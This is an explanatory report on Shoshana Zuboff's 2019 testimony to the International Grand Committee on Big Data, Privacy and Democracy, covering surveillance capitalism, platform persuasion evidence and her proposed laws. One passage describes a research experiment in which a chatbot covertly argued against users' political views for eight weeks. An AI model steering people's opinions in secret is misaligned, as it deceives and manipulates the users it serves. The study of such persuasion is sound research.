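# Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 testimony to the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy

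## What was the Grand Committee, and what was Zuboff's part in it?

Shoshana Zuboff is professor emerita at Harvard Business School and wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. On 27 and 28 May 2019 she spoke in Ottawa to the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy (the Grand Committee), a joint body of legislators from eleven countries. The Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (the Ethics Committee) hosted it. Zuboff told the legislators that disinformation, privacy breaches and unaccountable platforms share one cause, which she calls surveillance capitalism. She uses the term for an economic system that takes private human experience as free raw material, turns it into data and sells predictions of behaviour. She urged the legislators to outlaw its basic operations.

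### How the Grand Committee began

On 17 March 2018, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had taken the data of more than 50 million Facebook users. Their whistleblower was Christopher Wylie, a Canadian who had worked for the company. Later reports put the figure closer to 87 million profiles, about 600,000 of which may have belonged to Canadians, according to *The Inception of an International Grand Committee* by Savoie and Thibodeau, who were both analysts for the Ethics Committee. The newspapers linked the data to several campaigns, including those for the 2016 US presidential election and that year's British referendum on leaving the European Union.

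Jason Kint, who runs a trade association of publishers, described how Cambridge Analytica got the data when he testified in Ottawa, as recorded in the Ethics Committee's official transcript, *Evidence* (2019). A firm called GSR collected the data from Facebook under the guise of research. Cambridge Analytica then bought it and used it to target political advertisements. Kint said Facebook did almost nothing to make sure that GSR kept the data to itself.

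Microtargeting means showing different advertisements to small groups or individuals chosen from data about them. When a party advertises on television, its opponents see the same advertisement and can answer it. On 28 May, the investor Roger McNamee told the legislators that microtargeting allows as many campaigns as there are voters, with each one seen only by its intended recipient (*Evidence*, 2019). Jim Balsillie, a retired technology executive, wanted a ban on personalised online advertising in elections, and noted that Canada's privacy law did not cover political parties. Keit Pentus-Rosimannus, the Estonian delegate, thought rules for parties alone would be too narrow, since microtargeted advertisements about medicine or the environment could also do a lot of damage.

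The testimony contained little evidence of how many votes microtargeting moves. McNamee said that campaigners had used it in the United States to suppress the vote and that its effect on the British referendum was obviously "dramatic". He conceded that he could not say exactly how it had worked in Britain, and no witness on either of Zuboff's panels gave a figure for the effect. The affair had shown that personal data could leave Facebook on a huge scale and reach a political consultancy, but not that the data decided an election.

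Even so, five days after the first reports, the Ethics Committee adopted a motion to study what "platform monopolies" meant for privacy and elections, and how national or international law might address them. In London, the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was already inquiring into disinformation and "fake news". The two inquiries overlapped considerably, since both Wylie and AggregateIQ, a small firm that had worked on the Brexit campaign, were Canadian. Damian Collins, who chaired the British committee, testified before the Canadian one that spring, and the committees began to share information.

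When Bob Zimmer, the Conservative who chaired the Ethics Committee, opened the Ottawa hearings, he said the idea of a coalition of countries had come up in a pub. He had been in Washington for a summit with Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, a Liberal member of his committee, and Collins and Ian Lucas from the British committee. The four decided that countries would do better working together than alone.

The committee first met in London on 27 November 2018, with members from Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland, Latvia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its name came from the UK Parliament, where a "grand committee" is a forum for members to debate the affairs of their own region. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was formally invited but did not attend. The participants signed a short set of principles for regulating technology companies, the last of which was that the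 companies should make themselves fully answerable to national legislatures.

Canada offered to host the second meeting, and its Ethics Committee agreed to do so on 29 January 2019. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #132 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2019) records plans for a single day of hearings, with a spending limit of about $40,000 and visiting legislators paying their own way. By May, the hearings had grown to three days.

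### Membership and powers

Savoie and Thibodeau describe the Grand Committee as a series of meetings that existing national committees hold and to which they invite members of other parliaments. It was never a separate body, and the Ottawa hearings were formally five ordinary meetings of the Ethics Committee, numbers 151 to 155. The Ethics Committee explained in its final report, *International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy* (2019), that it had deemed the foreign legislators ex-officio members for those meetings, with authority to question witnesses. The visitors were also listed as witnesses, under the heading "Members of Other Parliaments". A similar arrangement in London had let visitors ask questions but not vote.

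The Grand Committee let legislators question a company in public on behalf of several parliaments at once, which no national committee could do alone. Its members could not make law together, and only the host committee could order a witness to appear, under the host country's law.

On the first evening Zimmer announced twelve countries: Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, St Lucia, Ecuador, Chile, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Singapore. The final report lists eleven, leaving out Chile. Zimmer named Chile's Chamber of Deputies again the next morning, but its representative had not arrived when Chile's turn to ask a question came, and the Ethics Committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2019) for that session includes no Chilean among the delegates.

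Membership had changed since London. Only four of the eleven countries, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Singapore, had attended the first meeting. On 9 May the Ethics Committee still expected Argentina, France, Latvia and Ukraine, but none of them came. Zimmer attributed some of the absences to elections at home. With so much turnover, the Grand Committee was more like a series of hearings in different places than a standing institution.

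### The summons to Zuckerberg and Sandberg

In April 2019 Daniel Therrien, Canada's privacy commissioner, found that Facebook had committed "serious contraventions" of Canadian law in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Facebook essentially dismissed the findings, BNN Bloomberg reported, and Therrien had no legal authority to enforce them. On 7 May the Ethics Committee heard Therrien in public, then met in closed session for 22 minutes. According to its *Minutes of Proceedings* (2019), it agreed in that session to summon Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. Two days later the members announced in *Committee Summons Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg to Appear* (2019) that the decision was unanimous.

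Zimmer told CBS News that Canada could enforce the subpoena only if the two executives entered the country. On the evening of 27 May, Charlie Angus, the New Democrat vice-chair, asked whether Facebook had replied. Zimmer said that neither he nor the clerk had received anything, though he had seen a news story saying the two would not attend. Facebook had by then confirmed this to Global News (2019) and was sending two policy executives, Kevin Chan and Neil Potts, instead.

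When Chan and Potts took their seats the next morning, the Ethics Committee passed another motion from Angus. The motion, recorded in the *Minutes of Proceedings* (2019) for that session, directs the chair to serve Zuckerberg, Sandberg or both with a formal summons if they arrive in Canada "for any purpose", and to recall the committee for a special meeting if the House is not sitting. Angus said it would apply if they came to Canada to go fishing, Scherer (2019) reported in *Canadian lawmakers fume after Facebook's Zuckerberg snubs invitation*. If either had ignored such a summons, the House could have found them in contempt of Parliament. In principle it can imprison people for that, though The Logic called the punishment extremely rare.

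Potts told the members that he was not familiar with Canadian parliamentary procedure and that both executives were committed to working with governments. Zimmer answered that if they were, they would be sitting in the two chairs in front of him. Zuckerberg's absence was inconsistent with his March article in *The Washington Post*, in which he called for new internet rules and said he looked forward to discussing them with lawmakers around the world.

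Global News reported that the order had no time limit. But a federal election was due in October, and in its June report the Ethics Committee could only invite its successors in the next Parliament to keep pursuing the matter.

Zuboff's testimony was slightly at odds with this focus on two people. On the evening before the session with the empty chairs, she had called Sandberg the "typhoid Mary" of surveillance capitalism for carrying it from Google to Facebook. Yet she also told the legislators that they could no longer identify the problem with particular leaders. She said there might be good reasons to limit the power of a Zuckerberg, but replacing the people in charge would leave the economic system in place.

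### Zuboff's two appearances and her brief

Zuboff first spoke on the evening of Monday 27 May, in a session that began at seven and lasted about an hour. Zimmer described the session as setting the stage. Each of the eight witnesses had seven minutes to speak. The legislators asked no questions on the record, but everyone talked informally in another room afterwards. Zuboff spoke seventh. She defined surveillance capitalism, explained how it makes money and warned about a "smart city" district that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned to build in Toronto.

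Kint, who opened the evening, leads Digital Content Next, whose roughly 80 members include *The New York Times* and the BBC. He called fraud, clickbait and disinformation symptoms of "unbridled data collection". His members also had a commercial stake in this. He estimated that Google and Facebook were taking 85 to 90 percent of the growth in digital advertising across North America and the European Union.

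Taylor Owen, an associate professor at McGill University, likewise treated disinformation and privacy breaches as symptoms of the platforms' design and incentives. Ben Scott, who had worked on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign and for Hillary Clinton, introduced himself as a "troubled idealist". He attributed the growth in Facebook's profits, from $1 billion in 2011 to $16 billion in 2017, to machine learning that kept people on the site and looking at advertisements. He added that technology amplifies social divisions but does not create them.

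Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, differed most from the evening's other speakers. She agreed that business models matter more than individual pieces of content, but she traced much disinformation to rivalry between states, which long predates Google. She also warned would-be regulators that officials of the Weimar Republic had tightened state supervision of radio to protect German democracy, and that the Nazis took over those controls as soon as they came to power.

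Three witnesses returned with Zuboff on the morning of Tuesday 28 May. Balsillie had been co-chief executive of Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry, and now chaired the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. McNamee had invested in Silicon Valley for 35 years and had once mentored Zuckerberg, but had since written *Zucked*, a book attacking Facebook. His proposal was the most drastic of the two days: that governments temporarily shut the platforms down, as Sri Lanka had recently done after a terrorist attack.

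Maria Ressa, who ran the news site Rappler, spoke by video from Manila. Over 14 months the Philippine government had opened 11 cases and investigations against her and Rappler and had arrested her twice. She had received up to 90 hate messages an hour. Even so, she did not want the platforms to go away, because people in the Philippines still used them to organise and Rappler was one of Facebook's fact-checking partners there.

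This second session ran from 8.31 to 10.23. Zuboff briefly summarized her argument and devoted most of her statement to what legislators should do, which she had not had time to cover the night before. Each delegation then had about five minutes for questions, and she answered members from Canada, Germany, Mexico, Morocco and St Lucia.

The representatives of Facebook, Google and Twitter began their own session fourteen minutes after hers ended, and Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla testified the following day. Zuboff therefore never had to answer a company's reply to her account, and nobody on either of her panels defended the advertising business as it stood. The other witnesses' agreement shows that several informed critics had reached a similar diagnosis, some of them already using her vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

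Her third contribution was a written brief, the only one that the Ethics Committee lists for the whole study. On the Tuesday morning she told the legislators that her remarks covered only some highlights of the longer statement she had submitted. The text is hard to find. The final report names her and refers readers to the study's web page but does not reprint any of the brief, so readers have to rely on her spoken remarks for what it contains.

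Mohammed Ouzzine of Morocco asked Zuboff whether the whole problem was one of ethics, on which nobody can legislate. In reply, she described a passage in the brief about a US Senate subcommittee that Senator Sam Ervin chaired from 1971, with members as politically far apart as Strom Thurmond and Ted Kennedy. It examined behaviour modification programmes in prisons, schools and hospitals. By her account, Ervin concluded that such programmes rob people of the autonomy on which freedom and democracy depend, and after four years the subcommittee's work ended all federal funding for them.

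## What did she say surveillance capitalism is, and does it threaten democracy as she claimed?

Zuboff began on the Monday evening by distinguishing surveillance capitalism from digital technology. Surveillance capitalism depends on digital technology, she said, but anyone can imagine the technology without it. She called confusing the two a "dangerous category error". Legislators who blame the search engine or the phone itself will think the only remedy is to give it up.

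In the Ethics Committee's transcript, Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism as a practice that spread from Google and Facebook to the rest of Silicon Valley, and then to insurance, retail, finance and manufacturing, so it is not a company or a person. Her example was Ford, whose chief executive, she said, wanted to stream data from 100 million drivers so that investors would value the carmaker as they valued Facebook and Google.

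### From experience to prediction

Zuboff said that capitalism grows by taking things that exist outside the market and turning them into things to sell. Industrial capitalism did this to nature, which became real estate, and she said surveillance capitalism does the same to private experience.

Suppose a woman searches for running shoes on her phone. The search engine records the words she typed, and perhaps also the time, her location and how long she looked at each result. The company needs some of these data to improve its search results. It keeps the rest, which Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, because they are useful for prediction.

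Companies then feed the surplus into machine-learning software, which Zuboff calls the new "means of production", Marx's term for factories and machines. This is the only role artificial intelligence has in her account. The software compares the woman with millions of other people and computes a prediction product, a forecast of what a person will do. Here the forecast is the chance that the woman will click on a particular advertisement. Zuboff says companies sell such forecasts to business customers in human futures markets. The first of these markets was targeted online advertising, where the forecasts were called click-through rates.

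Invented figures show why the forecast is worth money. One shoe shop offers the search company $1 for each click, and the software estimates a 2 percent chance that the woman will click, so showing her that advertisement would earn 2 cents on average. A second shop offers only 60 cents, but the software estimates a 5 percent chance that she will click, so its advertisement would earn 3 cents on average, and the company shows her that one. If its forecasts are poor, the company will often pick the wrong advertisement and earn less.

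In this example, neither shop sees the forecast. The shops pay for clicks, and the company uses its predictions to decide who sees what. The company is therefore selling access to people it has sorted by prediction, which "selling predictions" describes only loosely. *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (The Intercept, 2018) likewise described Facebook as renting out access to its users.

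The same article, based on a confidential Facebook document, describes something very close to Zuboff's prediction product. Under the name "loyalty prediction", Facebook offered to search its two billion users for the millions who were "at risk" of leaving one brand for another, so that the advertiser could reach them before they made up their minds. According to the document, Facebook could draw on data including location, Wi-Fi details, video viewing and friendships. Tim Hwang, who then directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, told The Intercept that advertisers had been trying to predict behaviour for decades, and that Facebook had added a greater quantity of data and the ability to make a separate forecast for each person.

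### Scale, scope and action

Companies in these markets compete on the quality of their predictions, and Zuboff derives three "economic imperatives" from that. The first is economies of scale. A company needs a lot of data, because one woman's search reveals little until software can compare it with the searches of millions of others. The second is economies of scope, which means the company also needs many kinds of data. Its predictions about the woman improve if her phone's location shows that she runs in the park every Tuesday. This is why data collection moved from the browser to phones, cars and homes.

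The last imperative is economies of action, the advantage a company gains by steering behaviour so that its predictions come true. The search company might hold the advertisement back until the woman has just finished a run, or attach a discount that expires within the hour. According to the Ethics Committee's transcript, Zuboff told the legislators on the Tuesday that the most predictive data come from intervening in this way. She quoted an unnamed data scientist as saying that his profession was learning to write the music and "let the music make them dance". She said that automating the flow of information about people was no longer enough and that "the goal now is to automate us".

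This step treats higher earnings and more accurate forecasts as the same goal. If the discount raises the woman's chance of clicking from 5 to 8 percent, the company earns more, but its forecast is no more accurate. Zuboff spoke of companies that "guarantee outcomes" to their customers, but nobody can guarantee an outcome that happens 8 times in 100. Companies still have an incentive to steer people. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, told The Intercept that once Facebook had made a prediction, it had "a financial interest in making it true". The Intercept added that it was unclear how Facebook could prove to an advertiser that it had changed anything.

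Zuboff also thinks the business depends on secrecy. She told Michel Picard, a Canadian member, that Google's data scientists had celebrated, in their patents and published research, that they could capture behavioural surplus without users knowing. She said surveillance capitalism "cannot exist" without the surveillance.

### The shadow text and the threat to democracy

According to Zuboff, the companies own two texts about each person. The public-facing text is what people knowingly provide, such as posts, messages and searches, including the woman's search for shoes. The shadow text is what a company infers about people and keeps to itself, such as the estimate that she will click. Laws that let people own, see or move their data cover only the public-facing text, so in her view they miss the source of the companies' power.

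She went further and said that all of the companies' revenue derives from the shadow text, which is too strong. Someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine has already told it what she wants, and a shoe shop would pay to appear on that page even if the search company inferred nothing else about her. Zuboff's point about secrecy has better support. The Intercept repeatedly asked Facebook what kinds of user data went into its behavioural predictions, and Facebook did not respond.

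She concluded from this account that surveillance capitalism attacks democracy "from below and from above". From below, it attacks the individual. Democracy needs people who can make up their own minds, and companies that modify behaviour on a global scale take that ability away. From above, it attacks through unequal knowledge. A few companies know "everything about us" while the public knows almost nothing about them, an imbalance she compared to the centuries before the printing press. She warned that in Sidewalk Labs' Toronto district, computation would start to replace local government.

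Establishing the attack from below requires evidence that the companies succeed in changing what people do. The attack from above requires only that they collect and infer a great deal in secret, even if their advertising never changes anyone's mind.

Zuboff used the same economic logic to explain why false and abusive material stays online. Antares Guadalupe Vázquez Alatorre, a Mexican senator, had described a Twitter rumour that the president was about to give a corrupt person a cabinet post, which continued even after he appointed someone else. She also asked what could be done for women whose sexual images circulate across borders. Zuboff replied that there is "no such thing as content moderation", only supply chains of behavioural surplus that the companies protect. She said they act only when they risk losing users' engagement or attracting legal scrutiny, because anything that limits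 the flow of data threatens their business.

This explanation is hard to test. Maria Ressa, drawing on Rappler's work with Facebook, had told the legislators that the company was trying to respond, though far too slowly. A defender of Facebook could cite that as a counterexample, and Zuboff could answer that the company was afraid of regulators. Almost any removal fits one of her two motives, so removals alone cannot show whether she is right. Internal records of what a company chose to leave up, and why, would be better evidence, but she cited none in her answer.

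### Six million predictions a second

Zuboff testified about FBLearner Flow, Facebook's internal system for building machine-learning models. She said a Facebook memo leaked in 2018 had shown that the system computed trillions of data points a day and produced six million "predictions of human behaviour" every second.

Both numbers are genuine, but Facebook (2016) had already published them on its engineering site two years before the leak, and the six million figure does not appear in The Intercept's article about the leaked document. In the post, Facebook wrote of "more than 6 million predictions per second" and did not add "of human behaviour". It said the predictions were used to rank stories in the News Feed, filter out offensive content, highlight trending topics and rank search results. Fortune reported that the system also predicted, for example, which user is in a photograph and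 which message is likely to be spam. A talk summary from @Scale, an engineering conference, also gives six million as the total across all of Facebook's major functions.

Some of these predictions concern behaviour, since one way to rank a feed is to estimate which posts a person will click on or answer, but others, such as recognising a face in a photograph, do not. Facebook did not publish the proportions, so the share of the six million that forecast what people would do is unknown. Six million a second is about 518 billion a day, or roughly 350 for each of the 1.5 billion users Fortune mentioned. Sorting posts and catching spam could plausibly account for much of that.

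Facebook told The Intercept that it was a "mischaracterization" to say it used FBLearner Flow for marketing, but confirmed that it used machine learning for advertisements. Loyalty prediction supports Zuboff's account better than the number does, because in that case Facebook was clearly offering advertisers forecasts of future behaviour.

### Do the companies succeed in steering people?

Companies clearly try to steer people's behaviour, and advertisers pay them to do it. Researchers have measured several times whether these attempts succeed and by how much.

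Zuboff cited Facebook's "massive-scale contagion experiments" as trials in herding and modifying whole populations. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the best known of these in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users. It left out some friends' posts containing positive words for one group, and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

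When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of 0.07 and 0.06 points. The standardised effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects add up on a large network, and that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Their arithmetic is fair, but they measured the words people typed, which may not match what people felt, and they did not measure purchases or votes.

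One of their lesser findings bears on the common claim, which McNamee repeated in Ottawa, that outrage keeps people active. Users shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words than their controls, while users shown fewer negative posts wrote only 0.3 percent fewer. In that week, at least, friends' positive posts did more to keep people writing than their negative posts.

The experiment is much better evidence of what Facebook was willing to do. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and nobody asked users about this particular study. After publication, Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects. He still found it "a matter of concern" that the company might not have fully respected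 the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

An earlier Facebook experiment, which Kramer and colleagues cite, gives Zuboff stronger support. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Bond and colleagues (2012) compared a sample of users with public voting records and estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them among friends of the people who saw it. The effect on each person was again tiny, well under one percentage point. But it did change political behaviour, and a company that showed such a reminder only to one party's supporters could affect the result of a close election. Still, the reminder openly asked people to do something that many already meant to do, which is well short of automating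 their behaviour.

The worry about Cambridge Analytica began with political advertising, and the largest test of such advertising was published long after the hearing. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. For six weeks, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political ads in some participants' feeds with other ads. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the political ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or visitors to their websites. Meta's staff took part in the research, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, and the company could not block publication.

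The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation, donations or opinions of the candidates. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect on Donald Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations. Removing only the targeted advertisements made no reliable difference either. One result, a shift in the vote towards Trump, was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

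Allcott and colleagues also found that the campaigns showed their advertisements largely to their own supporters and were mostly not trying to win over undecided voters. Of the presidential advertisements that the control group saw, 46 percent asked for donations and 26 percent tried to persuade.

The result does not rule out that political advertising affects votes. The participants had volunteered, and the study covered the last weeks of a divided election, when few people were still open to persuasion. An effect too small to detect among tens of thousands of people can also still be worth a campaign's money. The study's estimates are compatible with up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent, while an earlier study of television advertising estimated about six.

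The experiment also left the rest of the feed unchanged, while Zuboff's argument covers everything a platform arranges. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, come closer to testing that argument. They had people stay off the platforms in the final weeks before the same election. This had little or no effect on political views, hostility to the other party or belief in claims of election fraud. Neither study could measure any effects of ten years of use, or the effects on a country when everyone uses the platforms at once.

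A more recent experiment tested hidden steering directly, though with chatbots rather than advertising. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. In this experiment, software could persuade people by arguing openly, but the kind of background influence Zuboff's data scientist imagined had hardly any effect.

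These experiments all concern moods and politics, but Zuboff's account is mainly about commerce, where steering people may be easier because the stakes for each person are low. Her main example in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* is Pokémon GO, a phone game that sends players to real places to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses paid the game's maker to become destinations, and players went to them without having to change any beliefs. This is a good example of economies of action, but a player who walks to a restaurant to catch a Pokémon has lost much less autonomy than her phrase "behavioural modification" suggests.

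### Monopoly or mind control

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, made the best-known objection to Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks she believes the companies' advertising about themselves. Google and Facebook tell their customers they can change what people do, because their customers want to buy that ability, and critics then repeat the boast as a warning. In his view most of what looks like mind control happens because the companies are good at finding people already inclined to buy a product or believe a story, and let advertisers lie to them. The companies also decide what billions of people see, because those people have few alternatives. He thinks the companies' power comes from monopoly, and wants governments to break them up and make it easy for users to leave.

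The evidence on persuasion mostly supports Doctorow's view. The loyalty-prediction document was a sales pitch, and the 2020 campaigns used Facebook's targeting much as he would expect, to find their own supporters and ask them for money.

Zuboff's best reply, which she makes in her book, is that breaking up Google or Facebook could simply produce several smaller surveillance capitalists competing for the same data. Her testimony about Ford supports this, since a carmaker with many rivals was also drawn to the practice. If companies collect more data because they compete on prediction, more competitors will not stop them, and Doctorow's remedy would also need privacy law.

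His objection doesn't refute her argument from above either. Even if Facebook never changed a single vote, it could still hold detailed inferences about two billion people, who cannot read them and do not know which businesses are using them. That is a problem for democratic government because legislators and voters cannot control a practice they cannot inspect. This is a smaller claim than Zuboff's in Ottawa, where she told the legislators that the companies aimed to replace democracy with computation.

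## What did she ask legislators to do, and how did they respond in the room?

Zuboff began her case for new laws on the Tuesday with what she called good news. Surveillance capitalism had thrived "in the absence of law", so democracies had hardly tried to control it, rather than tried and failed. They had curbed destructive forms of capitalism before, she said, when they ended the Gilded Age, the late-nineteenth-century era of American industrial monopolies, and again in the 1970s with laws to protect air, water, workers and consumers.

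The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had already applied for a year. Keit Pentus-Rosimannus of Estonia told the witnesses that national authorities had received 95,000 complaints since it took effect. Jason Kint, the publishers' representative, had praised a decision by Germany's competition authority to limit how Facebook combines data from its own apps with data from the rest of the web.

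Zuboff looked to Thomas McCraw, a business historian whose *Prophets of Regulation* appeared in 1984, for guidance on what new law should look like. By her account, journalists and progressive reformers shaped the earliest American regulation, lawyers ran it from the New Deal to the early 1970s, and economists have dominated it since. She said McCraw had found that fairness mattered more than growth throughout, and that regulators failed when their strategies did not fit the industry they regulated. She predicted that elected officials, citizens and specialists would together take over from the economists.

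McCraw's book supports her point about fitting the rules to the industry, but it supports prohibition less. He admired the early Securities and Exchange Commission, which got accountants and stock exchanges to do much of its policing, and Alfred Kahn, the economist who dismantled federal control of airline fares. Both used what companies already wanted to do. A ban on an industry's main source of income works against what companies want, so regulators should expect constant evasion.

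### Outlawing the basic operations

Zuboff mainly asked lawmakers to "interrupt and in many cases outlaw" four operations, which the Ethics Committee's transcript records in general terms. The example of the woman who searched for running shoes shows what a law might have to do about each operation.

- Companies take private experience without asking and turn it into data. A law would have to stop the search company from keeping her location, or the time she spent on each result, once it no longer needs them to provide the search.
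- Prediction depends on extreme inequalities of knowledge. A law would have to make the company show her what it infers about her, or stop it from making the inference.
- Companies manufacture predictions from experience they have captured in secret. A law would have to forbid the company to use such data to estimate whether she will click.
- Companies trade in human futures. A law would have to stop the company from selling access to her on the strength of its estimate, although a shoe shop could still pay to appear beside every search for running shoes.

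She did not say which of the four to ban outright and which only to interrupt. She also left the role of consent unclear. The words "unilateral" and "secret" suggest that a company could collect data and make predictions if people knowingly agreed, but she attached no such condition to the ban on markets in human futures. Taken literally, that ban might also cover a car insurer that sets prices by predicting who will crash. Allowing these practices with consent would let companies ask for it in a pop-up window and continue much as before, while banning them regardless of consent would forbid a bargain that some people would willingly make.

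Other witnesses came closer to wording a legislature could use. Kint suggested asking whether large platforms should be allowed to use data from millions of websites and apps for any secondary purpose, which would cover much of what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus. Roger McNamee, the former Facebook investor, wanted at a minimum to ban web tracking, the scanning of emails and documents, third-party trade in data, and "ambient surveillance" by products such as voice assistants. An inspector could check for most of these practices without deciding what counts as private experience.

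### Why owning your data would not be enough

The same example shows why Zuboff thought that rights to own, see or move data would not cover the shadow text of inferences. If the woman downloads her data, she gets her searches back but not the company's estimate that she will click. If she moves to a rival, the first company can keep what it has learned, and the second can make its own predictions from the data she brings. Ownership could also make the trade easier by letting people sell their data.

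Zuboff told the legislators that people would never get access to the shadow text, according to the transcript of the Monday session. But the GDPR already gave people the right to ask for a copy of their personal data, and its definition of personal data is broad enough to include many inferences. Enforcing that right against a company that guards its methods is difficult, however, and the GDPR's separate right to move data covers only what people have provided, which fits her criticism. McNamee told Pentus-Rosimannus that the regulation covered none of the data gathered through web tracking or bought from third parties. He was wrong about the law, though his complaint that enforcement was slow and the fines trivial was easier to defend.

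Zuboff later developed the idea of a right to see inferences. In *Caveat Usor* (2020), a book chapter, she argues for "epistemic rights", meaning entitlements to learn and to know, and treats privacy as their effect. This makes her demand that lawmakers tackle inequalities of knowledge more specific, but still leaves open whether a company that discloses a prediction may keep selling it.

### Helping competitors and organising users

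Her second remedy was to give an advantage to companies that reject surveillance capitalism. She called the existing business a market failure, because people want an alternative and nobody supplies one on a large scale. She said new competitors would need to form alliances and build an "alternative ecosystem", and predicted they could attract "just about every person on earth" as customers.

She did not name a subsidy, tax or purchasing rule that would provide the advantage. But Jim Balsillie, the former BlackBerry executive, suggested ending the tax deduction businesses get for certain online advertisements, which would make advertising more expensive and subscriptions relatively more attractive. McNamee proposed taxing microtargeted advertisements and using competition law to make room for new companies.

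McNamee also said that competitors could replicate Facebook within weeks. They might copy the software that quickly, but people use Facebook because their friends are there. Balsillie had described his own success at BlackBerry in terms of such network effects, in which a service becomes more valuable as more people join. A law to help competitors would probably have to let people on a new service exchange messages with people still on Facebook, and Zuboff did not mention this.

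Her third remedy was for lawmakers to support new forms of collective action. She compared this to the legal protection workers won nearly a century ago for their rights to organise, bargain and strike. Her examples were cities looking for an alternative to Google's plans, communities resisting the harm caused by "disruption", and gig workers seeking fair pay.

The comparison works best for the gig workers, who have an employer of sorts and can withhold their labour. Someone who only uses a search engine has no wage to negotiate, and the company would hardly notice the loss of one person's data. A law giving users something like a union would have to specify who may represent them, require the company to bargain and protect participants from losing their accounts, but Zuboff left these points open.

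### Do informed users "want no part of it"?

The second remedy depends on demand. Zuboff told the legislators that "every piece of research" over the last decades had shown that users reject surveillance capitalism once they learn how it works. Surveys give this claim a good deal of support. In *Americans Reject Tailored Advertising* (2009), Turow and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the American adults surveyed did not want advertising tailored to their interests. When interviewers described particular ways of gathering the data, that share rose to between 73 and 86 percent.

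Turow, Hennessy and Draper found something similar in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). Of the Americans they surveyed, 91 percent disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge. The researchers concluded that many people give up data because they feel powerless to prevent it. But they also offered people a more realistic choice, a supermarket discount in return for data. Those who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to accept it, whereas Zuboff said all the research showed the reverse.

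Experiments show that people's privacy choices depend heavily on which option they start with. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards. Some received an anonymous $10 card and could exchange it for a $12 card that would link their purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Others started with the $12 card and could exchange it for the $10 one, but only about one in ten did. Both groups were choosing between the same two cards, so neither figure measures what people "really" want. The difference suggests that a law making privacy the default would change behaviour more than a law that only gave people the option.

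A much larger test began in April 2021, when Apple started requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Firms that measure app advertising count the answers differently. A year later, Flurry put the share who agreed at about a quarter and AppsFlyer at nearly half. Adjust reported about 35 percent in early 2025. Most people refuse when it takes one tap, but a large minority agree, and few in either group can know much about what happens to the data.

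Zuboff was right that most people dislike tracking and will refuse it when refusing is easy. There is much less evidence for her forecast that nearly everyone would move to a company that didn't track them. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not track its users, had been running since 2008 but still handled less than 1 percent of the world's searches in 2019. Habit and Google's payments to be the default on phones and browsers explain part of that.

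### Shutdowns, taxes and the risk of censorship

Zuboff endorsed all six of Balsillie's recommendations:

- end the tax deduction for certain categories of online advertising
- ban personalised online advertising in elections
- put political parties under strict data rules
- protect whistleblowers
- make executives and directors personally liable
- create a new institution for like-minded countries.

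These proposals would make the advertising business more expensive, riskier for its managers and less useful to campaigns, but none would outlaw the four operations. Balsillie was most confident about personal liability. He told Ian Lucas of the British delegation that directors become more careful when they have to sign a statement and answer for it. Jens Zimmermann, a German Social Democrat, agreed, saying that in his experience with Germany's law on illegal content online, personal accountability had caused the networks the most trouble.

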